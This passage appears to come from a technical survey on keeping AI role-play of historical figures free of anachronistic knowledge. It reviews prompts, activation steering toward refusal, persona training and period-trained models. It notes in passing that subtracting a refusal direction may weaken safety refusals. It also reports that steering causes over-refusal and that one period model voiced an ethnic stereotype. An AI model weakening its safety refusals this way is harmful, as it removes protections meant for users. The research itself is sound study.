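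A model may not need an exact date to rule something out. In the anachronism test in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, the model judges only whether a president could have done something in office, answering "Possible" or "Not possible". One example in the prompt is James K. Polk appearing in a photograph, which is possible. GPT-4.1 did very well on this test. A similar check would be a good first step when a user asks Darwin about the double helix, but it wouldn't rule out a question about Mendel, who published during Darwin's lifetime.

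The presence check loses the most reliability when applied to history instead of fiction. A novel shows who was in the room, and a reader can treat anything it leaves out as not having happened. The historical record has gaps, as with Darwin and nuclein, so a check for a historical figure needs "uncertain" as a third answer. ReverieMem's category of common knowledge is also harder to fill in, since somebody has to decide what a well-read Englishman of 1882 would have learned from newspapers and conversation.

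Limiting retrieval by date also takes more care for historical figures than for fictional characters. An early chapter of a novel usually reveals only what the author wanted readers to know by then, but a modern biographer writing about 1868 may explain gemmules by comparing them with genes. A filter based on the date of the events would let that comparison through. The filter should use the date of writing instead, which favours letters, diaries and books from the period over the Wikipedia articles that Zhang and colleagues searched. The checking calls can still use modern sources, because checking a question requires knowledge of what came later.

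These results may make the methods look better than they are, since Ahn and colleagues chose their four series partly because models already know them well. Sadeq and colleagues found that replies were less accurate for less popular characters. A model can probably date most events in Darwin's life from memory, but for an obscure botanist it would need the documents even to tell which questions to decline.

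## Shifting the model's internal activations toward refusal

Even when a check correctly finds that Darwin never read Mendel's paper, the model may ignore the hint and discuss the paper anyway. Activation editing, also called steering, is more direct. A developer finds a pattern of activations associated with declining and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes a question. In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2025) tried this on role-playing models and compared it with fine-tuning.

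### The RoleRef benchmark

Liu and colleagues extended TimeChara to build RoleRef, a set of 44,763 questions for characters from novels. GPT-4o wrote the questions and model replies from summaries of the novels and from character profiles. About a quarter are ordinary questions the character can answer. The rest conflict with the character's knowledge in one of four ways. The table gives an example of each for Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, and an invented counterpart for Darwin.

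| Conflict | Question for Gandalf | Counterpart for Darwin |
|---|---|---|
| Another story's world | Why did Aunt Petunia dye Dudley's old clothes grey for Harry Potter? | How does the double helix copy itself? |
| Contradicted profile | How can I become as omnipotent as you? (His profile says he is not omnipotent.) | How did you become such a fine mathematician? (His profile says he was a poor one.) |
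| False event | How did you use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders on the way to Weathertop? | What struck you most when you read Mendel's paper? |
| Missed event | Were you there when Goldberry said farewell to Frodo and his friends? | How did Bishop Wilberforce look when Huxley answered him at Oxford in 1860? (Darwin was ill and stayed away.) |

Only the question about another world should get a simple "I don't know." A good reply to the others usually corrects the user, so "refusal" in this research includes correcting the user as well as declining to answer.

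The correct answers to some of the questions are debatable. One question for Gandalf is whether he recommended the Prancing Pony inn to Frodo. In the novel, Tom Bombadil recommended it, and Liu and colleagues count a yes from a model playing Gandalf as a mistake. But in the 2001 film, Gandalf tells Frodo to meet him there, so the model's answer may have come from the film.

### Which conflicts models handle badly

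GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 2 on nine criteria, and the figures below are average scores. The models' prompt included an instruction to refuse questions beyond the role's knowledge.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Another world | Contradicted profile | False event | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
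| Llama-3.1-72B | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

These scores average nine criteria, so they are not refusal rates. Only two of the criteria directly concern spotting the problem and declining, and the others include style, personality and factual accuracy. A reply that got zero on those two and full marks on the rest would still score 14/9, or 1.56. GPT-4o's 1.49 on false events is therefore much worse than it looks.

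GPT-4o's near-perfect score on other worlds seems to contradict Han and colleagues, who found that the model usually answered questions about people and characters from outside the role's world. The results probably differ because RoleRef's prompt asked for refusals and its questions were open-ended, whereas Han and colleagues listed the correct answer among the options.

### Rejection and direct-response regions

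Liu and colleagues argue that models refuse a question when its conflict with the character is visible in their activations, and otherwise tend to miss the conflict. They trained probes on the activations to separate questions a character should answer from those it should refuse. The probes were more accurate on questions that involved other fictional worlds or contradicted the character's profile than on questions about false events or events the character missed. The models' scores followed the same pattern.

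Liu and colleagues also mapped the activations with t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbouring points close together. On the map for Llama-3.1-8B, each character's questions form a cluster. Questions about another world lie apart from ordinary ones, in what the researchers call a rejection region. Most questions about false and missed events overlap with ordinary questions, in a direct-response region where the model tends to simply answer.

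Such a map can suggest where to look, but an overlap between two groups doesn't show that the model lacks the information, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the original thousands of dimensions. A gap between the groups doesn't prove that the model has detected a conflict either, since an unusual name such as Aunt Petunia could produce a gap by itself.

The probes use all the dimensions, so they are better evidence, but they had little training. Liu and colleagues used 200 examples each of ordinary questions, other worlds and false events, in batches of 512 for ten rounds, which allows only about 20 updates to the probe. The training examples included no missed events, so low accuracy on those may only mean that the probe did not generalise to them.

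Tests by Zhang and by Han and colleagues showed that a model can often recognise a boundary and still cross it. This may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' account. A direct question about what the character knows makes the model work out the boundary, but a question about an inn or a farewell may not. In that case, the activations would lack this information when the probe reads them, even though the model could produce it if asked.

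Plausibility probably matters too. Llama-3-8B's Gandalf firmly denied helping the Black Riders across the Fords of Isen, since that would contradict everything he stands for. Recommending an inn is just the sort of thing he would do. (His denial also claimed that he had hindered the Riders at the fords, which does not happen in the novel.)

### How the editing works

For each character, Liu and colleagues collect N conflicting and N ordinary questions and record the model's activations for each at every layer. If cᵢ and oᵢ are the activations for the i-th conflicting and ordinary question at one layer, the rejection direction d is the average difference:

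d = [(c₁ − o₁) + … + (c_N − o_N)] / N

In some dimensions, the difference varies a lot from pair to pair, so the average may be mostly noise. The method sets a dimension of d to zero if the variance of its differences exceeds a threshold τ, which gives d′.

When a new question arrives with activations h, the method measures how closely they point in the same direction as d′, using cosine similarity:

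sim(h, d′) = (h · d′) / (‖h‖ ‖d′‖)

If the similarity is above a second threshold, θ, the method replaces h with h + λd′, where λ sets the strength of the shift. It repeats this at each layer.

A toy example with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. A real model of this size has about four thousand dimensions per layer.

| Pair | Conflicting question | Ordinary question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
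| 1 | (5, 2, 4) | (0, 0, 1) | (5, 2, 3) |
| 2 | (5, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 4) | (4, 2, −3) |
| 3 | (3, 3, 5) | (0, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 3) |

The average difference is (4, 2, 1). The variances of the three dimensions are about 0.67, 0 and 8. With τ = 1, the third dimension becomes zero, so d′ is (4, 2, 0).

Suppose a user asks Gandalf about Aunt Petunia, and the activations are (2, 2, 1). Their similarity to d′ is 12 / (3 × 4.47), or 0.89. This is above the threshold θ = 0.5, so with λ = 0.5 the method adds (2, 1, 0), which gives (4, 3, 1) and makes a refusal more likely. If a question about Goldberry's farewell produces (1, 0, 3), the similarity is only 0.28, so the method doesn't change the activations, and the model may well answer as if Gandalf had been there.

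The second case points to a weakness in the design. Liu and colleagues define the rejection region as the questions whose similarity reaches θ, and the direct-response region as those below it, but the method edits only activations above the threshold. Taken literally, this means it shifts the activations of questions already in the rejection region and skips the questions that most need moving. The method can still help with hard questions, because a question might pass the threshold at some layers and not others, or a low threshold might let many through, but it should help least when the activations look ordinary.

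### Editing compared with fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared four methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For the Llama models, LoRA trained 6.8 million numbers instead of 8 billion. Editing trains no weights and adds very little computation per reply. The table gives the four models' average scores, again judged by GPT-4o.

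| Method | Ordinary questions | Another world | Contradicted profile | False event | Missed event | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.54 |

The main advantage of editing activations is that it barely harms answers to ordinary questions, which both kinds of training make noticeably worse. About three-quarters of RoleRef's questions call for a refusal or correction. If the training data had the same mix, the models may have learned to doubt questions too readily. Training on more ordinary questions might have reduced the harm, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying this.

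The gains on conflicting questions are modest. If nothing else changed, a rise of 0.1 would mean that roughly 23% of replies went from complete failure to full marks on the two criteria about spotting the problem and declining.

The gains from editing also differ widely between models. Qwen2-7B accounts for much of the average gain, improving by 0.24 overall, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the other three. On questions about another world, the other three barely changed because they were already near the maximum score.

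LoRA had the largest average gain on missed events, mostly because Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.88 to 1.38, matching GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.05 on ordinary questions, so LoRA looks like the better choice for that model. Mistral-7B got worse on both missed events and ordinary questions with either kind of training. Developers should therefore test the methods on the model they plan to use instead of relying on the average.

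### Do other judges agree?

GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference replies, and graded the results. To check for possible bias, Liu and colleagues had five fans of the novels rate Llama-3-8B on ten questions of each kind per character.

| Method | Ordinary questions | Contradicted profile | Missed event | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.57 |
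| LoRA | 1.84 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Editing | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.57 |

The fans gave editing and full fine-tuning the same overall score, only slightly above that of a plain prompt. Editing did best on contradicted profiles and did not improve results on missed events, as expected if the method struggles with questions whose activations look ordinary. GPT-4o's scores, however, had shown a gain of 0.14 from editing on missed events for the same model.

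Three other model judges, Qwen-Max, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro, also gave the methods similar overall scores. For Llama-3-8B, these averaged 1.54 for editing, 1.55 for each kind of fine-tuning and 1.49 for the prompt. Editing therefore scores about the same overall as fine-tuning and does less harm to ordinary conversation, but it isn't clearly better at making a character decline.

Results were similar on MT-Bench, a general chat test. On its role-play questions, the edited Llama-3-8B scored 8.30 out of ten, compared with 7.70 after LoRA and 7.05 after full fine-tuning. The comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it shows that editing did less damage than training, but not that editing improved the model.

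Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the edited models and found that these usually detected conflicts over false and missed events better than probes on the fine-tuned ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because adding the same vector to only some questions makes them easier to tell apart from the rest, whether or not the model has become better at recognising what Gandalf knows.

### From Gandalf to Darwin

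All of RoleRef's characters are fictional, and its four kinds of conflict do not include events in a character's own future. Python is probably as foreign to Beethoven as Aunt Petunia is to Gandalf, so editing the activations might work well for such questions, although a good prompt may already be enough. Asking Darwin about Mendel's ratios is more like asking a character about a false or missed event, because the question sounds like his usual subject and the activations may well look ordinary.

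The method also needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used on most commercial models. Liu and colleagues tested editing only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and warn that larger ones may bring new difficulties. A direction taken from Llama-3.1-8B also improved refusals in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model.

### Better pairs of questions

Later research suggests that the choice of example questions matters a lot. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model that was not playing a role. They used pairs of questions that share a template, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. Directions computed from 64 such pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions computed from unrelated sets of questions.

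Liu and colleagues took their questions about other worlds from characters in other series, so the two sets differ in subject as well as in whether the character can answer. Numbering the questions as pairs doesn't remove the difference in subject, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two sets' averages, however the questions are matched. The pairing affects only which dimensions the method discards as noise.

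A developer could ask a model playing Darwin what he makes of Naudin's experiments with hybrids, which Darwin knew about, and then ask the same about Mendel's. A set of such pairs would come closer to isolating the boundary between what Darwin knew and what he didn't. However, the model might still learn only that Mendel is the more famous name, so in some pairs the more famous name should be in the question Darwin could answer.

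Steering with better directions can still cause over-refusal. When Itai and colleagues added a direction on every question, with no threshold, the model also declined more questions it could have answered. Steering the early layers often made the text break down into repetition, and the useful effects came mainly from steering the middle layers.

They also found that the directions for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests partly overlap, so subtracting one could reduce the other kinds of refusal. If a simulated Darwin declines too much, subtracting the rejection direction to make him more talkative might also weaken the model's safety refusals. They did not test this in role-play.

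*Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, warns of the same general bias towards refusal. To counter it, the paper uses a gate that adjusts the strength of the shift for each question. The gate averages a few internal features associated with abstaining and converts the result into a multiplier. This is smoother than an on-off threshold but has the same weakness, since the gate applies almost no shift if the model's activations don't already indicate that it should decline.

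### Steering toward a period

Another possibility is to push the model towards the character's era, so that modern ideas become less likely in any reply. *TARDIS* (2025) averages the activations for text from each of two periods and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector between the periods. The method is meant to keep models accurate on text from a different time, not to make them ignorant of later events.

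*Time Travel Engine* is closer to role-play. It has a model do the same tasks under prompts for different eras, averages the differences in activations, and in some versions mixes in activations from real historical texts. Steering towards Early Modern English changes an answer about the good life into "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue".

The eras are far too broad for most characters in this field. The English ones run from 450 to 1150, 1150 to 1500, 1500 to 1700, and 1700 to the present, which puts Darwin in the same era as the smartphone.

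Leaks also remained common. In the test of historical knowledge, averaged over the three older eras, the lowest share of named things that came from the future was 18.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. In a separate test of how style affects leaks, Qwen2.5-14B's share was as low as 16.9%. These tests compare ways of building the vector with each other and not with a good prompt, so they don't show whether steering works better than prompting.

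The period is also hard to separate from the writing style. Removing the main stylistic part of the vector increased leaks for the oldest era, but not for the two later ones. A museum that wants a medieval monk to speak readable modern English might have to accept more anachronisms.

Making a model act as if it were in a particular year seems no easier. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) amplified internal features tied to individual years and found that this did not consistently override the model's existing sense of the present. Even if it did, it would change what the model tends to write rather than remove what it knows. Sturgeon and colleagues' probes of belief suggest the same of other methods.

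### Letting a check decide when to push

The main difficulty with Liu and colleagues' method is deciding when to edit the model's activations, because they are least informative about the hardest questions. The system could use the checks on dates and access to decide instead. If the knowledge card records that Darwin had not read Mendel, the system could add the rejection direction for questions about Mendel's work, whatever the similarity score, and make no edit for questions about pangenesis.

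This combination would make most sense for models that receive a correct hint and don't follow it, as GPT-3.5 often did in Ahn and colleagues' tests. Mixed questions would need care, since a push towards refusal could stop a model playing Darwin from defending his gemmules as well as from discussing Mendel's peas. The prompt or training examples would still have to supply Darwin's puzzled voice. Liu and colleagues did not test this combination, but doing so would take fairly little work, since the direction needs no training and a developer could compare the hint alone, the push alone and both together on the same questions.

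## Whether the later knowledge is hidden or absent

Prompts, checks and steering all leave a model's later knowledge in its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could remove some of that knowledge or only hide it. A period-trained model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date, should never have the later knowledge.

### What persona training changes

Sturgeon and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen-3-8B play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character, sorted by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. These are examples for Darwin:

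| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The luminiferous aether was an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. The main comparison is between false statements Darwin believed and false statements he would have rejected. If training makes the model mark the first kind as true but not the second, it has changed more than the model's wording.

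The researchers tried four ways of giving a model its character. Three of them were a detailed prompt, a set of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never named the character, and ordinary persona fine-tuning on 300 exchanges that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.

The fourth, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes replies that follow this description, and preference training teaches the role-playing model to favour them over its own out-of-character replies. The role-playing model then trains on passages in which it describes itself as the character.

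Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on 800 true and 800 false factual statements, with scores scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but scores for the character's own errors rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. On Qwen they rose by 0.04, to 0.36. Both scores are well below the 0.86 for claims that were true and accepted at the time.

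Open Character Training had a deeper effect than ordinary fine-tuning. The fairest comparison is how much further the character's own errors moved towards "true" than errors the character would have rejected. On Llama, the difference was 0.20 after Open Character Training and slightly negative after ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen, the two methods were much closer, at 0.09 and 0.05. Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after Open Character Training than before it.

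### Whether the character stands by its beliefs

In a second test, after the model stated one of the character's mistaken claims, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A model judge decided whether the character stood by the claim. In a separate test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge decided whether the model had reasoned from it.

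| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Open Character Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama stood by the claim | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen stood by the claim | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama reasoned from the claim | 34.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen reasoned from the claim | 26.4% | 53.8% |

In one example, the fine-tuned Darwin said that the aether pervades all of space. When challenged, he said he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This reply suits Darwin, whose prompt described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain the overall result, because the fine-tuned characters stood by 64.9% of the claims that were both true and accepted in their time.

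A model playing Darwin isn't very convincing if it abandons his belief in gemmules as soon as someone mentions experts, so Open Character Training could help with the part of the knowledge card that lists his mistakes. It is less clear that the training would help the model decline questions. Rejecting the idea that continents move is different from never having heard of plate tectonics, and a model can call a theory false and still explain it in detail. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test how often their characters revealed knowledge they shouldn't have.

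### What the probes may be measuring

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. The probes were trained on plain facts and falsehoods, so they may respond differently to a superseded theory such as the aether, which educated people once repeated as fact.

The results also depend on which layer of the model the researchers probe. They trained the probe on plain text but applied it to text in a chat format. In Llama's middle layers, the probe did no better than chance after this change, so they relied mainly on a deeper layer where it still worked well.

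The result most relevant to leaks is weaker evidence because it comes from one of the layers where the probe was unreliable in chat format. With a prompt, the probe's scores for modern facts the character couldn't know fell by about as much as its scores for facts the character knew (1.73 and 1.61 on the probe's raw scale). If the scores are accurate, the prompt did not specifically lower the model's confidence in the later facts.

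Another problem is that Open Character Training changed the direction in the activations that separates true from false. The lower scores for modern truths appeared with a probe trained on the new model but not with the original probe. The behavioural test is better evidence, since Llama denied those truths more often.

The two kinds of test also partly agree. Among the fine-tuned characters, claims that scored one standard deviation above the average on the probe survived a challenge about 27% of the time, compared with about 7% for claims one standard deviation below it. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that the probes measure something that affects what the model says. Training models on harmful advice until they became broadly misaligned shifted the probe scores more than role-play did.

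So ordinary role-play probably hides a model's later knowledge, and nothing in these results suggests that Open Character Training deletes it.

### Leaving the later text out

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. Their alternative is Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on text up to a cutoff date. According to daily.dev, the cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, and training used 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

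Models with different knowledge cutoffs are useful for point-in-time role-play. A developer could ask the 1929 and 1933 models about Germany's future, and neither answer should reflect knowledge of the Second World War. Göttlich and colleagues say that such models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than prompted models do, but they support this claim with a description of the method rather than measurements.

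*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes in much more detail how to build such a model. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections.

The researchers selected documents by date, then removed modern additions such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses. They also built the model's vocabulary of word pieces from the old text, because a modern vocabulary would contain words that did not exist in 1913.

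### Teaching the model to converse without modern examples

A model trained this way can only continue a text. To hold a conversation, it also needs instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies. Developers often have a modern model write these replies, but these replies would reintroduce the modern facts and phrasing that the date filter had removed. Even if asked to write in an old style, the modern model might still use modern words and ideas.

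Luo and colleagues therefore took the replies from historical passages. If V(p) is the set of words in passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", a reply y is acceptable only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

Any numbers in a reply must also appear in the passage. A program discards replies that break the rule, with some allowance for scanning errors and different word endings. For example, a reply based on a passage about pigeons could mention "breeds" if the passage did, but could not introduce "genes". The rule restricts only words, but a modern idea would be hard to express in the words of one old passage.

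The first training set had 1,000 such replies. Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each one, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. The researchers added 30 longer dialogues from sources such as catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates. They then used the 1,000 examples to teach the 1913 model to write questions, which produced a second set of 287,860 question-and-reply pairs.

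Every question was written to fit an existing answer, so this training gives the model little practice at declining. That makes sense for a general research model, but a developer of a historical character would have to add that practice.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger period-trained model whose creators accepted more modern influence. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded its replies during preference training, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. The creators acknowledge that feedback from a modern model makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, an earlier version talked in lists, like a modern web article.

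### How much these models know and leak

To test the cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how surprising each model found a description of the event. If a model gives a text of B bytes the probability P, its surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂ P / B

Surprise began to rise around the cutoff for the period-trained models but stayed roughly level for the modern Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that the cutoffs worked overall, but an average over many events can hide a few leaks.

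They therefore also asked the models directly. After removing descriptions that contained a year, and events that a modern model could not identify, they had 1,744 questions. Each described an event and asked whether the model knew of it and, if so, what it was and when it happened. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the lenient standard required only the detail.

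| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events known, strict | Earlier events known, lenient | Later events leaked, strict | Later events leaked, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger training set | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller training set | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
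| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A low leak rate means little if the model can answer almost nothing correctly. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, leaked no later knowledge, but it failed every question about earlier events under the strict standard.

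The results are more informative for the larger models. If TypewriterLM with the larger training set had known later events as well as earlier ones, it would have correctly answered 6.2% of the 1,168 later questions, or about 72, but it correctly answered about one. On the same assumption, Talkie would have correctly answered about 354 of its 1,025 later questions, but it correctly answered none under the strict standard and about nine under the lenient one. Leaving out later text therefore removed nearly all the later knowledge that this test can detect.

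The test's main limitation for role-play is that it counts only correct answers as leaks. A model that made up a story about every later event would have a leak rate of zero, so these figures don't show how often the models declined.

The figures for earlier events show how weak the models are. When asked what a wheel is, TypewriterLM replied that it is a circular disk "revolved by a locomotive". On easy school science questions it scored 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters.

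Part of the gap comes from the wording of modern tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Qwen3-4B, the modern model, still led by 14 points.

Poorly transcribed scans also limit these models. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

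*Chronologic* (2026) compares how well Talkie and recent commercial and open models represent the past. Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 94.4 for Kimi K3 and 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Kimi K3 also beat Talkie on fidelity to the date, 94.8 to 87.7. Talkie scored highest of the three on human authenticity, with 32.1 to Gemini's 27.4 and Kimi K3's 24.0. A modern model therefore has much more knowledge of the past, although a period-trained one may have a more natural voice.

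### Later knowledge that gets in anyway

Removing later text reliably requires accurate document dates. In a reply to a user, TypewriterLM gave 27 November 1918, five years after its cutoff, as the date Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue dated the whole series to 1882, the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the catalogue dated to 1789.

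Talkie has a similar problem. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had built a classifier to find anachronistic documents, but it did not prevent these leaks, which they blame on wrong dates and on later additions to old books, such as introductions and footnotes.

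Careful checking can remove much of this material, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) shows for Polish. Kocur gathered about 3.1 billion words published from 1800 to 1918 and trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, for about $104 in computing costs. Before cleaning, 331 documents in the collection contained the word "hitler".

However, a list of modern words produced many false alarms. For example, "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a 1908 loan ran until 1968, and the scanner had misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia. After reading examples and adjusting the rules, Kocur excluded 3,733 documents. Later text still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection, including a translation of Proust from the late 1930s that the library had filed under the period of the original work.

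Dating is harder still when books carry no publication date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose knowledge was meant to stop at 1840. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model, when given the Qing reign names up to that of the emperor in 1840, continued with his successor's.

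A second attempt classified the books with a modern language model and removed late passages with rules. The new model no longer named the next emperor. But a search of the training text for signs that the rules had not used found at least four whole books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924. None of the tests on the finished model revealed this contamination, so a model's good behaviour doesn't prove that its training text was clean.

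In an online forum, DGoettlich explained that Ranke-4B's developers drop documents whose date is uncertain in the source, and use the latest date when a document has several possible ones (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). This would help with the serials that misled TypewriterLM only if the catalogue listed the later dates.

### Inventing an answer instead of declining

A model that has never learned about an event may still answer a question about it. Kocur asked the largest Polish model to continue sentences about events after 1918. It put the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if this were a union between two crowns. These continuations are convincing as period prose and reveal no later knowledge, but the right reply from a nineteenth-century Pole would have been to ask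 what the European Union is.

The comparison is a little unfair because this model can only continue text and has never learned to reply to questions. Still, the tendency isn't surprising. A gap in a model's knowledge doesn't by itself produce an admission of ignorance, since the most probable continuation of a confident sentence is another confident sentence.

The Chinese model did something similar with "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century term for a train. The first version, whose training text was contaminated, identified it as a train. The corrected version answered that the carriage was named for the force of fire. That is a reasonable guess from the parts of the word, and someone who had never seen a train might well have made it. In role-play, such a guess would be fine if the character presented it as a guess.

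Forecasts are another case in which answering may be better than declining. The Decoder shows Talkie's prediction that a second world war was unlikely because "The madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and its warning of lingering hostility in Europe, both of which a person in 1930 could have written.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge. Levine and colleagues gave Talkie several examples of Python programs and asked it to complete another. The problem included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The period-trained models managed only very simple programs like this one, so Talkie would be unlikely to write quicksort if a user asked for it while Talkie was playing Beethoven. But Talkie didn't respond to the Python problem with the puzzlement that a person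 of 1930 would have shown.

A developer could use protective scenes to teach a period-trained model to express such puzzlement. The usual scenes would be counterproductive, though, because a visitor who asks about the double helix introduces the term to a model that had never encountered it. Scenes about invented machines and theories, mixed with questions about obscure subjects the character did know, might work instead.

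### A whole era instead of one person

A date cutoff gives a model an era's knowledge, but Darwin knew only some of what had been published by 1882. TypewriterLM's cutoff is 31 years too late for him, so the model could discuss the rediscovery of Mendel's work or use the word "genetics" and stay within its cutoff. Even a cutoff in 1882 would include Mendel's paper, so a period-trained model would need the Darwin knowledge card as much as a modern one.

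A strict cutoff would also remove much of what is known about Darwin. His autobiography and many of his letters first appeared in *The Life and Letters of Charles Darwin* in 1887, five years after his death. As with retrieval, the developer can solve this by using the date of writing rather than publication, as Liu did for the Chinese books. The training data could then include Darwin's letters but leave out his son's commentary and the notes of modern editors.

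These models also absorb the prejudices of their sources. When Kocur gave the two larger Polish models a period heading about Jews in Galicia, both continued it as a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. Given neutral openings, the largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of those 320 continuations and judged three to be prejudiced, too few to estimate a reliable rate. The project advises against offering the models to the public without a filter.

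Some of this may be historically accurate, and a historian may need to see it. But a museum would not want its simulated Darwin to voice a prejudice that came from a newspaper rather than from Darwin himself. The surviving texts that libraries have scanned are also an uneven sample. About four-fifths of the Polish text comes from one digital library in Kraków, and TypewriterLM's sources are mainly American and British.

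For a particular historical person, a modern model with a good prompt and checks is therefore the more practical choice at present. It contains much more information about the person, it can identify anachronistic questions, and developers have better tools for controlling how it declines. However, its later knowledge can always leak. A period-trained model makes more sense when any hindsight would spoil the result, as in a study of how people in 1913 viewed the future, and when the voice of the time matters more than one person's biography.

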